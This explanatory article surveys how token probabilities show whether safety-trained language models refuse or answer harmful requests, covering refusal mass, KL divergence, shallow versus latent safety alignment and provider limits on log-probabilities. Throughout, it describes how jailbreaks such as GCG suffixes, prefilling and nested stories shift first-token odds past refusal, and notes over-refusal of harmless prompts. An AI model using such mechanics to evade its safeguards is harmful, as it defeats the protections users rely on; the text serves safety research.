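# Token probabilities of harmful answers and refusals in safety-trained language models

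## How token probabilities decide between refusing and answering

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Companies train the models they release to decline harmful requests, and the models generate refusals in this same way. At the first position of an answer, "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.02, or the reverse, but the user sees only the token that was picked.

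Researchers can use token probabilities to estimate how close a model that refused came to answering, and how close a model that answered came to refusing. There are two competing interpretations of their results. The first, shallow safety alignment, is that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, so anything that gets the model past those tokens without a refusal bypasses most of the training's effect. The second, latent safety, is that the model already has a capacity to recognise harm or to refuse that doesn't show in its output, and that better decoding or a little more training could bring out. Both could be true of the same model, and testing either requires some arithmetic.

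### From scores to words

The model's direct output is a list of logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(v | x) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Here x is the prompt plus any text already written, z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to every logit leaves them unchanged, while a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

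Take an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens that has just received a harmful request. At the first position of its answer it computes these scores:

| First token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 5.0 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| I | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Here | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Sorry | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

"Sure" and "Here" are compliance tokens, which usually begin an answer to the request. "Sorry" is a refusal token, and for now we can also treat "I" as one, since it can begin "I cannot". The refusal mass is the sum of the probabilities of "Sorry" and "I", which is 0.15.

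The response depends on the decoding rule, which is the method for picking a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so this model always opens with "Sure", despite the 0.15 probability of a refusal opening. Sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so about 15 responses in 100 would open with "I" or "Sorry". Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 2, the gaps between logits halve, "Sure" falls to 0.53, and the refusal mass rises to 0.31 (calculated from unrounded figures). At temperature 0.5, the refusal mass shrinks to 0.02. Temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking, so greedy decoding still picks "Sure" at any temperature.

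Two further rules truncate the list by removing the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k set to 2, "Sure" gets 0.88, "I" gets 0.12, and "Sorry" can no longer occur. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities total at least p. With p set to 0.9, it keeps "Sure", "I" and "Here", because the first two total only 0.896, and it also removes "Sorry". Likewise, in a model that mostly refuses, a higher temperature makes compliance tokens more likely, and truncation may remove them.

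The first token is only the start. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, a paper on defending models while they generate, lay out the rest of the loop: each new token joins the text, the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position, and the process stops at an end marker or a length limit. By the chain rule of probability, a whole answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on has the probability

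p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose that after "Sure" the invented model goes on to a harmful answer nine times in ten and otherwise switches to a refusal. The probability that it opens with "Sure" and then gives a harmful answer is 0.79 × 0.9, or about 0.71. The opening word strongly affects the outcome here, but training can change the second factor separately.

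### Where the probabilities come from

A base model has learned only to predict text, and it continues a harmful question in whatever way similar text tends to continue. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning they show it prompts with model answers, refusals among them, and raise the probability of each token in those answers given the tokens before it. Preference training works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, apply it to prompts that each come with a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻, and minimise the average of

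−ln σ( β × ( ln( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − ln( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training penalises drift from the reference. The loss falls when the safe response gains more log-probability over the reference than the unsafe one does. A model that has gone through training of this kind, and as a result tries to help but refuses harmful requests, is an aligned model. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes an aligned model answer a request it would normally refuse. Xu and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a shift in the odds: it succeeds when tokens that serve the attacker outweigh the refusal tokens, which stay on the list.

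### Measuring one position

The simplest measure is token rank, which is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. "Sorry" has rank 4 in the example. Xu and colleagues use rank to observe that refusal tokens remain near the top of the list under attack. Temperature doesn't change rank, but rank doesn't show how probable a token is. A fourth-ranked token may have a probability of 0.04 or of one in a million, and in the second case it would almost never be sampled in ordinary use.

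Refusal mass keeps the size. For a set R of refusal tokens it is

M(x) = Σ p(v | x), summed over every v in R

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, compute this sum at the first position of the answer in order to detect harmful prompts from the model's own output. One run of the model gives the number exactly, with no sampling. Because the interesting values often lie close to zero, it helps to convert them to log-odds:

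L(x) = ln( M(x) / (1 − M(x)) )

The example has log-odds of −1.77 at temperature 1 and −0.78 at temperature 2. A rise in refusal mass from 0.001 to 0.01 is almost invisible on a plot of probabilities, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Hu and colleagues convert the probability of each token in the vocabulary to log-odds separately before feeding the results to their detector.

Refusal mass can mislead because it depends on which tokens are in the list R. Hu and colleagues used three tokens, "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I", for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They included "I" because a Llama 2 answer that starts with it is usually a refusal, but another model may use the same word to open "I'd be happy to help". In the invented example, dropping "I" from the list cuts the refusal mass from 0.15 to 0.04. To tell which figure is right, someone has to look at the next token, or sample some answers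 and read them. A short list also undercounts refusals because it misses those that open with other words, such as "Unfortunately" or "As".

Refusal mass also doesn't show why a model is about to decline. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) recorded the log-probabilities of the first answer token across about 3,000 chats. Some harmless requests produced log-probabilities close to those of refused harmful requests. These were mostly incomplete requests, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. The log-probabilities for a cake recipe request also moved closer to those of refusals when the system prompt forbade the assistant to give that recipe. High refusal mass is therefore good evidence that the model will refuse, but weaker evidence that it has detected any harm, which the latent-safety reading requires.

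Kainan and Zychlinski trained a simple classifier to sort chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation from the first-token log-probabilities alone. It was right more than 99% of the time on three small open models, and about 97 to 98% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, the labels came from the prompts, so every request from a standard set of harmful prompts counted as a refusal, whether or not the model refused it. The experiment therefore shows that first-token probabilities separate kinds of request very accurately, but it does not test the case that matters most for safety, where the first token suggests one kind of answer and the model gives another. Reasoning models complicate the measurement because their first token begins a chain of thought. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking phase and measured the probabilities after it, but these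 models seldom have an empty thinking phase in normal use.

### Comparing two models

To find out what training changed, researchers run two models over the same text and compare their distributions at each position. The usual summary is the KL divergence. If P and Q are the two models' distributions for the next token, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Computing it at every position gives the per-token KL divergence, which shows where in an answer two models differ. Suppose the base model in the invented example gives "Sure", "I", "Here" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.07 with the aligned model as P and 0.05 with the base model as P. Because the order changes the result, a figure is hard to interpret unless the order is stated.

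KL divergence measures how much a model's token probabilities changed, but not which tokens became more likely. A model that learned to open with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" could show a large divergence at the first token and be no safer. The divergence at each later position also depends on the text before it. To measure it at the fiftieth token, a researcher must first choose forty-nine tokens for both models to read, and a harmful answer, a refusal and a recipe will give different curves.

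Per-token suppression is narrower and closer to the question. Kumar and colleagues take an unsafe response that already exists and ask, for each of its tokens yₜ, how much less probable the aligned model makes it:

δ(t) = ln p_unaligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln p_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A suppression δ of 1 means the token has become 2.7 times less probable, and a δ of 3 means about 20 times less probable. For "Sure" in the example, δ is 0.13. Averaging this log-ratio over every possible next token, weighted by the unaligned model's probabilities, gives the KL divergence in which P is the unaligned model. Kumar and colleagues averaged δ over 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128.

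The "unaligned" models were released models from which someone had removed the refusal behaviour, not base models, so δ there measures what DPO restored. Starting from a base model could give a different curve.

Suppression does not show where the lost probability went. It may have moved to a refusal or to a different wording of the same harmful step. Suppression is also relative, so a token that falls from 0.9 by a factor of 20 still has a probability of 0.045, which is enough to appear regularly across many samples. An aligned model might almost never reach position 100 of an unsafe response on its own, so a measurement there describes what the model would do if the earlier tokens were already in place. That is the relevant measurement for some attacks, such as prefilling, in which the tester fixes the first tokens of the answer and lets the model continue.

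### Measuring whole answers

The refusal rate is the share of complete sampled answers to one prompt that are refusals. With n samples,

refusal rate(x) = (number of refusals among the n answers) / n

Hu and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one of several key phrases. Checking past the first word resolves the ambiguity of "I", but the method still misses refusals that open in an unexpected way. It also requires generating 100 full answers instead of running one pass through the model, and it adds sampling error. If the true refusal rate is one half, an estimate from 100 answers will typically be off by about five percentage points.

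Sampling error matters more when few false alarms are allowed. Hu and colleagues tested how well different measures detect harmful prompts, using 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts given to Llama 2. The refusal rate from 100 samples separated the two groups with 80.5% accuracy, and the logit of the single token "Sorry" did so with 81.0%. When they allowed false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts, the refusal rate caught none of the harmful prompts, while the logit of "I" caught 31%. They attribute this to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If Llama 2 declines a few harmless prompts almost every time, 100 samples will give those prompts a refusal rate of exactly 1.0, and no harmful prompt can score higher. A logit has no such ceiling. The 31% is a rough number because a 1% limit on 100 harmless prompts allows only one false alarm, but the ceiling would affect any measure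 that counts samples.

Sequence log-probability scores one particular text. It is the chain rule in logarithms:

ln p(y | x) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Researchers use logarithms because the probabilities of whole texts are very small. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, and at 500 tokens the probability has 22 zeros after the decimal point. A tiny probability for one harmful text doesn't mean a harmful answer is unlikely, because a vast number of other texts would do the same harm. Longer texts also score lower because of their length, and dividing the log probability by the number of tokens only partly corrects this.

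The measure is more useful for comparing responses to the same prompt. Kumar and colleagues report how often a trained model gives the safe response of a pair a higher log-probability than the unsafe one. Even this comparison can miss large differences in how often models give harmful answers. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the version trained with standard DPO ranked 86.1% of the pairs correctly and the version trained with their own method ranked 88.8%, but the two versions' rates of harmful answers differed by 24.8 points on three outside sets of harmful requests. Part of that gap is probably because the outside requests covered kinds of harm that were rare in training. But ranking two prewritten texts is also a different task from writing one, and the text a model would write by itself may resemble neither.

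Query risk asks about harm directly. It is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful:

q(x) = Σ p(y | x) × h(y), summed over all possible answers y

where h(y) is 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 if it is not. The sum covers every wording, so the problem of the refusal list disappears. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible answers is astronomical, and the plain way to estimate it is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If the true risk is one in a thousand, 100 samples will contain no harmful answer about nine times in ten. The risk also belongs to a model together with its decoding rule. Under greedy decoding a prompt has one answer, and q is either 0 or 1.

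Query risk and refusal rate don't always add up to one, because an answer can be vague, wrong or harmless without being a refusal. Query risk also differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer under a given attack. The attack success rate is an average over prompts, so it can look reassuring even when a few prompts carry nearly all the risk. Both measures depend on who or what judges an answer to be harmful. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it against human annotations on 200 responses, finding 93% agreement. Disagreement on 7% of cases is tolerable when harmful answers are common, but it would obscure a true risk of one in a thousand.

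### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read the full distribution of token probabilities at every position. If a company serves a model only over the internet, outsiders see only what the company chooses to return, and in late 2026 the leading providers return very little.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request can include log-probabilities, temperature and top-p only if it sets the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so outsiders cannot get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but the access it gives may be limited, and it only covers the models with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested the earlier models GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could get the log-probability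 of the chosen token, but several of the models returned server errors when a request asked for two or more alternatives. A refusal mass cannot be calculated from the chosen token alone.

Developers can call Claude models through OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1, caps higher values at 1, and accepts only the default top-p of 0.99. Outside testers can therefore sample from these models at only one combination of temperature and top-p.

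In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Google's cloud platform could return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer, J_Kvt, later found that the newer models returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply on Google's forum said this was intended for the whole 3.X series. Google then restricted the 2.5 models, from September 18, to people who had already used them, according to its change log (Google, 2026). It had deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k that July, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). It is unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, returns log-probabilities, because its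 announcement in the change log doesn't mention them. xAI's software has an option for requesting log-probabilities, according to the documentation of Pydantic, a Python library, but this does not establish that current Grok models support it.

Providers that return alternative tokens return only a short list. Kainan and Zychlinski got the top 20 tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The refusal mass is at least the total probability of the refusal tokens on that list, and at most that total plus the probability left over for tokens outside the list. The KL divergence can't be calculated from the list, nor can the suppression of an unsafe token outside the top 20. The Gemini half of the experiment can no longer be repeated, because Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026.

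For GPT-6 Astra, the newer Claude models and the Gemini 3 series, outsiders can only count sampled answers. This lets them estimate a refusal rate and a query risk at the provider's own settings, but not measure rank, refusal mass or suppression, or how any of these changes from the first token to the fiftieth. A hundred samples will usually all be refusals whether the true refusal rate is 99.9% or 99.9999%, although a model with the first rate is a thousand times more likely to answer on any one try. The position-by-position evidence comes from small open-weight models. Hu and colleagues worked mainly with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues with five models of about that size, and Kumar and colleagues with models of 1.7 to 9 billion. Only the developers of the largest closed models, and anyone they grant access, can check whether those models have the same profile.

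## Refusal and compliance words at the start of an answer

When a small, well-trained open model receives a plain harmful request, a refusal token is usually the most probable opening by a wide margin. A successful jailbreak usually makes a compliance token the most probable opening instead. In 2024 Xu and colleagues observed that refusal tokens still rank near the top in these cases, and concluded that the model has some awareness of the attack. This is an early form of the latent-safety reading. Testing it requires comparing these openings with how models begin their answers to harmless requests.

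### Plain requests

In *SDialog*, a paper about a software toolkit for building and studying chatbots, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) measured first-token probabilities in Llama-3 8B Instruct, another open model from Meta. They took harmful requests from standard test sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, then averaged each token's probability over each group. The most likely first token for harmful requests was "I", with an average probability of 0.95. For harmless requests it was "Here", at 0.26.

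The first words of compliant answers probably vary more because a translation, a recipe and a sum each need a different opening, while the same refusal fits almost any harmful request. *SDialog* gives "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as a typical refusal, and *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports that refusals of different harmful inputs start with very similar tokens.

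An average probability of 0.95 for "I" could mean that the probability is about 0.95 on every harmful request, or that it is close to 1 on 95% of them and close to 0 on the rest. In the second case, the model would answer a few requests almost every time, and we couldn't tell this from the average. Other refusal tokens may account for part of the remaining 0.05.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found the same pair of words with a different method, the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer of a model into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For harmful instructions, the most frequent token was "cannot" in the early layers and "I" in the later ones. For harmless instructions, it was "Here". The paper also trained models to write out the user's intention before answering, and in those models "first", "the" and "to" were common for both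 kinds of instruction. A new answer format can therefore remove the difference between first tokens for harmful and harmless instructions, whether or not the model has become less safe. The same problem arises with reasoning models.

The choice of words to count matters too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on answers that the Instruct model had given to harmful questions. The token "I" had gained the most probability, averaged over the whole answer, followed by "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can" and "cannot". "Sorry" was not among the ten tokens that had gained the most.

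They then prevented Qwen2.5-7B from using any of the top 50 tokens. The attack success rate on a set of harmful prompts rose from 33.5% to 41.5%, while blocking 50 random tokens left it at 34.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens. But most attacks still failed, so the model had other ways of avoiding a harmful answer.

Llama-3 8B Instruct is fairly well trained, and other models answer plain harmful requests far more often. Xu and colleagues tested five open models on two sets of plain harmful requests and with six jailbreaks. The table gives the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase from a list, so an off-topic answer counts as a success for the attacker.

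| Model | Plain requests (AdvBench) | Plain requests (HEx-PHI) | Six jailbreaks, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 0–32% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 17% | 40–100% |
| Guanaco | 28% | 37% | 59–100% |
| Falcon | 80% | 55% | 62–96% |
| Dolphin | 90% | 89% | 82–100% |

Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a model could open with a refusal only if a refusal token ranked first. Refusal tokens must therefore have ranked first for Llama 2 on nearly all the plain requests, and probably on most of the attacked ones. Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, meaning its developer did not want it to refuse.

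### Under a jailbreak

According to the abstract of *SafeDecoding*, tokens representing harmful content are more probable than those representing harmless responses, but refusals still appear among the top tokens. The first claim applies to models under a successful attack and to models with weak safety training, such as Falcon and Dolphin. When an aligned model receives a plain harmful request, the harmless tokens are usually more probable.

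There is little published evidence that refusal words stay near the top of the ranking when an attack makes a compliance word the most likely first word. Xu and colleagues give one example, in which Vicuna-7B receives a harmful request under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens. "Sure" has a dominant probability, and "I", "Sorry" and "As" rank below it. The paper also analyses Llama 2 and Vicuna under four attacks, but it reports only that refusals had a non-zero probability, not how many prompts left a refusal token in the top five or ten. The success of the defence built on this observation is indirect support, because the defence can choose only tokens that the undefended model already ranks fairly high.

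Two later papers also examine the first token under attack. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) paired harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions that it answered. Generating full answers for every test would have taken too much computing time, so they used the KL divergence between the two first-token distributions as a proxy for the difference between refusing and complying. They then altered the model's internal activations on the jailbreak version to reduce that divergence. On a Llama model, an average of six changes was enough to restore refusal. The first-token distribution therefore tracks refusal well enough to guide such changes, although KL divergence doesn't show where the refusal tokens rank.

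Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) under three attacks, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination. They used a list of compliance tokens and a list of refusal tokens and calculated a margin:

S = (mean logit of the ten highest compliance tokens) − (mean logit of the ten highest refusal tokens)

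A positive margin is weak evidence that the model leans towards compliance. Just before the first token, the average margin was positive in all twelve combinations, including two in which 95% of the attacks failed. The sign also depends on the word list. On one set of 60 prompts to Llama 3.1, the average margin was +4.0 when Park and colleagues added compliance words and −2.6 when they cut both lists down to five entries in total. These changes hardly affected how well the margin separated successful from failed attacks, though that set contained few successes. Margins are useful for comparing prompts under a fixed list, but a single margin can't show that compliance "outranks" refusal.

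The ranks of refusal tokens support the SafeDecoding observation less strongly than its single example does. In successful jailbreaks, the refusal tokens ranked low. In a separate test on Llama 3.1, over all positions in the answer, only 2 to 3% of the refusal tokens were among the model's top 20 candidates, or about one token out of 51. Refusal words as a group do not stay near the top under attack, though a single familiar word such as "I" may well do so.

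### What a high-ranked refusal token proves

Xu and colleagues write that the presence of refusals in the list of possible tokens reveals "an inherent awareness of the model of jailbreak attacks". A non-zero probability alone doesn't show this, because softmax gives every token a non-zero probability after every prompt, including "Sorry" after a request for a cake recipe.

Rank is better evidence, because only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary can be near the top. But rank also needs a baseline. "I" and "As" can open perfectly helpful answers, and if "I" is in the top five for most prompts, finding it there under a jailbreak shows nothing about the jailbreak. The informative quantity is a contrast. With L for the log-odds of the refusal mass, x for the harmful prompt and x′ for a harmless prompt in the same format,

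C = L(x) − L(x′)

Suppose a jailbroken request has a refusal mass of 0.01. If a harmless request in the same format also has a refusal mass of 0.01, the contrast is zero and the refusal tokens give no information about harm. If the harmless request has a refusal mass of 0.0001, the contrast is 4.6. The model will almost certainly answer both requests, but its refusal probabilities for them are clearly different.

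Safety training itself can lift refusal tokens everywhere. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, started from a research copy of Alpaca-7B, trained it with DPO to be helpful, and then trained it with DPO again to be safe. They gave the models from before and after the safety stage 500 prompts made of randomly chosen tokens. For each token v they averaged the change in its logit at the first position:

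b(v) = average over random prompts r of ( z_after(v | r) − z_before(v | r) )

When the input was random tokens, the logits of "sorry", "cannot", "unfortunately", "no" and "none" rose much more than those of other tokens. Random tokens contain no request, so b would have been close to zero if the training effect were specific to harmful requests. The bias grew when Tran and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They found a similar bias when they removed nearly 2,000 examples whose responses began with negative words and trained again.

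Tran and colleagues found the bias with random text, and the string that GCG appends often reads like random text. Some of the probability of "Sorry" in the Vicuna example could therefore come from a general increase that any odd-looking prompt would produce. This is only a possibility, because they studied a different model with a different kind of safety training.

They then subtracted the bias b from the safety-trained model's logits at each of the first 20 positions as it generated answers. The model refused fewer harmless requests, and in one setting its win rate for helpfulness against the original model rose from 0.59 to 0.67, while its safety scores stayed high. These results suggest that some of what the model learned depends on the prompt. If the training had only made refusal words more likely for every prompt, removing the bias should have made the model much less safe.

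### The contrast with harmless prompts

Hu and colleagues provide the best reply to the objection because they compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. They argue that the model assigns refusal a higher probability when a prompt is harmful, even if it goes on to answer. They describe this figuratively, writing that "it is as though some part of the LLM wants to refuse", but the claim about probabilities can be tested.

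Their small experiment with sampled refusal rates gave mixed support. Over 100 samples, the rates were high for most harmful prompts and low for most harmless ones. But a single sample per prompt separated the two groups with 78.0% accuracy, almost as well as ten or 100 samples. If Llama 2 had usually answered many harmful prompts but refused them in, say, 20 of 100 samples, the larger samples should have helped much more. The sampled rates seem mainly to show which prompts Llama 2 nearly always refuses, including some harmless ones.

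The first token carries finer information. Hu and colleagues built a detector that uses the whole vocabulary instead of a list of refusal tokens. For each token v they take its log-odds of being the first token and rescale them to a common range, which gives f(v, x). The score for a prompt is then

score(x) = b + Σᵥ w(v) × f(v, x)

where b is a constant and the training sets the weights w from labelled prompts. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. The detector costs almost nothing to run, because the model has to compute these logits anyway before it can answer.

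The detector was trained on 4,698 harmless and 384 harmful examples from ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from chatbot users. The test set had 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 harmful ones. With false alarms held to 0.1%, or about five harmless prompts, the detector caught 42.5% of the harmful prompts (about 154). LlamaGuard, a separate model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, caught 5.3% (about 19). With false alarms allowed to reach 1%, the detector caught 81.2% and LlamaGuard caught 49.7%.

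Part of that advantage comes from training on the same kind of data as the test. When Hu and colleagues trained the detector on prompts from a different collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 33.4% of the harmful ToxicChat prompts at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This comparison is fairer, and the detector's result is still about six times LlamaGuard's. On LMSYS-Chat-1M itself, the detector caught 66.9% and OpenAI's moderation service caught 63.7%, but the service did slightly better at an even stricter limit on false alarms. The first token contains a strong signal of harm, though other methods can match it on easier prompts.

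It is less clear that the signal reflects a tendency to refuse. Hu and colleagues found that the detector worked better on models that were more resistant to jailbreaks, as their explanation predicts. But a version built on GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training, also caught 9.4% of the harmful ToxicChat prompts at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That is far below the 43.9% for Llama 2 in the same comparison, but above LlamaGuard. GPT-2 had not learned to refuse, so its first-token probabilities must have reflected the topic or style of the prompt. Some of the signal in Llama 2 probably comes from the same source. Testing one model before and after safety training would show how much, but the comparison does not include such a pair.

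The weights are also mixed evidence. In the detector trained on all the ToxicChat examples, "Unable" and "Cannot" were in the top 1% of weights and "I" was in the top 7%, but "Sorry" was at around 80%, where nearly all weights are close to zero. "Sorry" may still be informative, because this kind of penalty tends to drop a token when others carry the same information. In the detector trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it was in the top 3%. Hu and colleagues conclude only that the information "could be partially based on LLMs' intention to refuse".

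### Prompts that got through

The detector results do not settle what happens when a jailbreak succeeds. A quarter of the harmful test prompts in ToxicChat were jailbreak attempts, but Hu and colleagues do not report them separately, and they did not test optimised attacks. Park and colleagues come closer to a direct test. For each attack they also wrapped 60 harmless requests in the same format, which controls for odd-looking text, and they report where the successful attacks fell between the harmful and harmless averages. From those figures one can calculate how much less the successful attacks leaned towards compliance than the harmless requests did, just before the first token:

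| Model | Multi-turn manipulation | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Nested story (DeepInception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Mistral | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The differences are in logits, so a difference of 4 means that the ratio of compliance-token probability to refusal-token probability was about 55 times lower than for the harmless requests. The difference was at least 0.4 in ten of the twelve combinations, so in most cases the output still differed between harmful and harmless requests even though the model answered the harmful ones. The difference was almost zero in the other two, Llama 3.1 under GCG and Mistral under the nested story. Several of the averages are based on very few successes, including three for each of the first two entries in the multi-turn column and five for Llama 3.1 under GCG.

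This is better evidence for latent safety than the presence of "Sorry" in a ranked list, but the objection from GPT-2 applies here too. The refusal list includes "illegal", "harmful" and "dangerous", and a model with no inclination to refuse might still give those words more probability after a question about a crime.

The Qwen2.5 results show why detecting harm and refusing need separate measurements. Under GCG, the successful attacks on Qwen2.5 had almost the same average margin as all the harmful prompts, and both averages were far from the harmless one. The first token separated harmful from harmless requests but barely predicted which harmful ones the model would answer. Park and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack has a higher margin than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. Before the first token, the AUC was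 0.85 for Llama 3.1, 0.74 for Gemma 2, 0.65 for Mistral and 0.56 for Qwen2.5.

Other researchers have since used output probabilities to screen prompts. Park and colleagues cite two detectors from 2025, one by Candogan and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, that flag jailbreaks from the first token or a single pass through the model. *SelfGrader* (2026) uses number tokens instead of refusal words. It asks a separate guardrail model to rate the user's request and reads the logits of the number tokens that could serve as the rating. This avoids the ambiguity of "I" and the chat model's bias towards refusing. However, the score reflects the guardrail model's rating, so it doesn't measure how close the chat model came to refusing the request.

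## How refusal weakens further into an answer

First-token probabilities measure how likely a model is to open with a refusal, but not what it will do if it opens differently. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment is shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They argue that a deeply aligned model could recover and behave safely even after a harmful start.

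### The opening and the rest

Query risk, the probability that one sampled answer is harmful, can be split at the first token:

q(x) = Σᵥ p(v | x) × q(x, v)

Here q(x, v) is the probability of a harmful answer once token v is in place. If only compliant openings lead to harm, the query risk is the probability of a compliant opening times the probability of a harmful answer after it. Take two invented models:

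| | Compliant opening | Harmful answer after that opening | Harmful answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Both models look safe at the first token, and a test with 100 sampled answers would probably find no harmful ones from either. But after a compliant opening, Model A gives a harmful answer nine times in ten and Model B one time in a hundred. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, yet the model would write the rest if the first token were already in place.

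The same split can be made at any position. Deep alignment requires the risk to stay low after one, ten, and a hundred tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues don't say how many tokens count as "a few". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition, in which the aligned and base models' distributions differ by less than a chosen small amount at every position after some position t₂. Both definitions concern how far training moved the probabilities, which doesn't determine whether the model behaves safely after a harmful start.

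Plain refusals nearly all begin the same way, which is a first hint that the alignment is shallow. Qi and colleagues gave two aligned models the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, an open model from Google, began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. A few tokens could therefore be enough to produce the refusal, especially since base models given such an opening usually go on to refuse too. But a deeply aligned model might also use one stock phrase every time, so evidence of shallowness has to come from later in the answer.

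### Divergence along a harmful answer

To compare the models at later positions in harmful answers, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the 330 requests. At each position in those answers, they computed the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model, once for Llama-2-7B and once for Gemma-7B. In both cases the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They conclude that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training is in the opening tokens.

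"Budget" is a loose metaphor here. The average divergences at successive positions would add up to the total divergence between the two models only if the text were sampled from the aligned Llama 2, which would almost never write these answers. The curve shows how much the two models' next-token predictions differ on text that a third model wrote.

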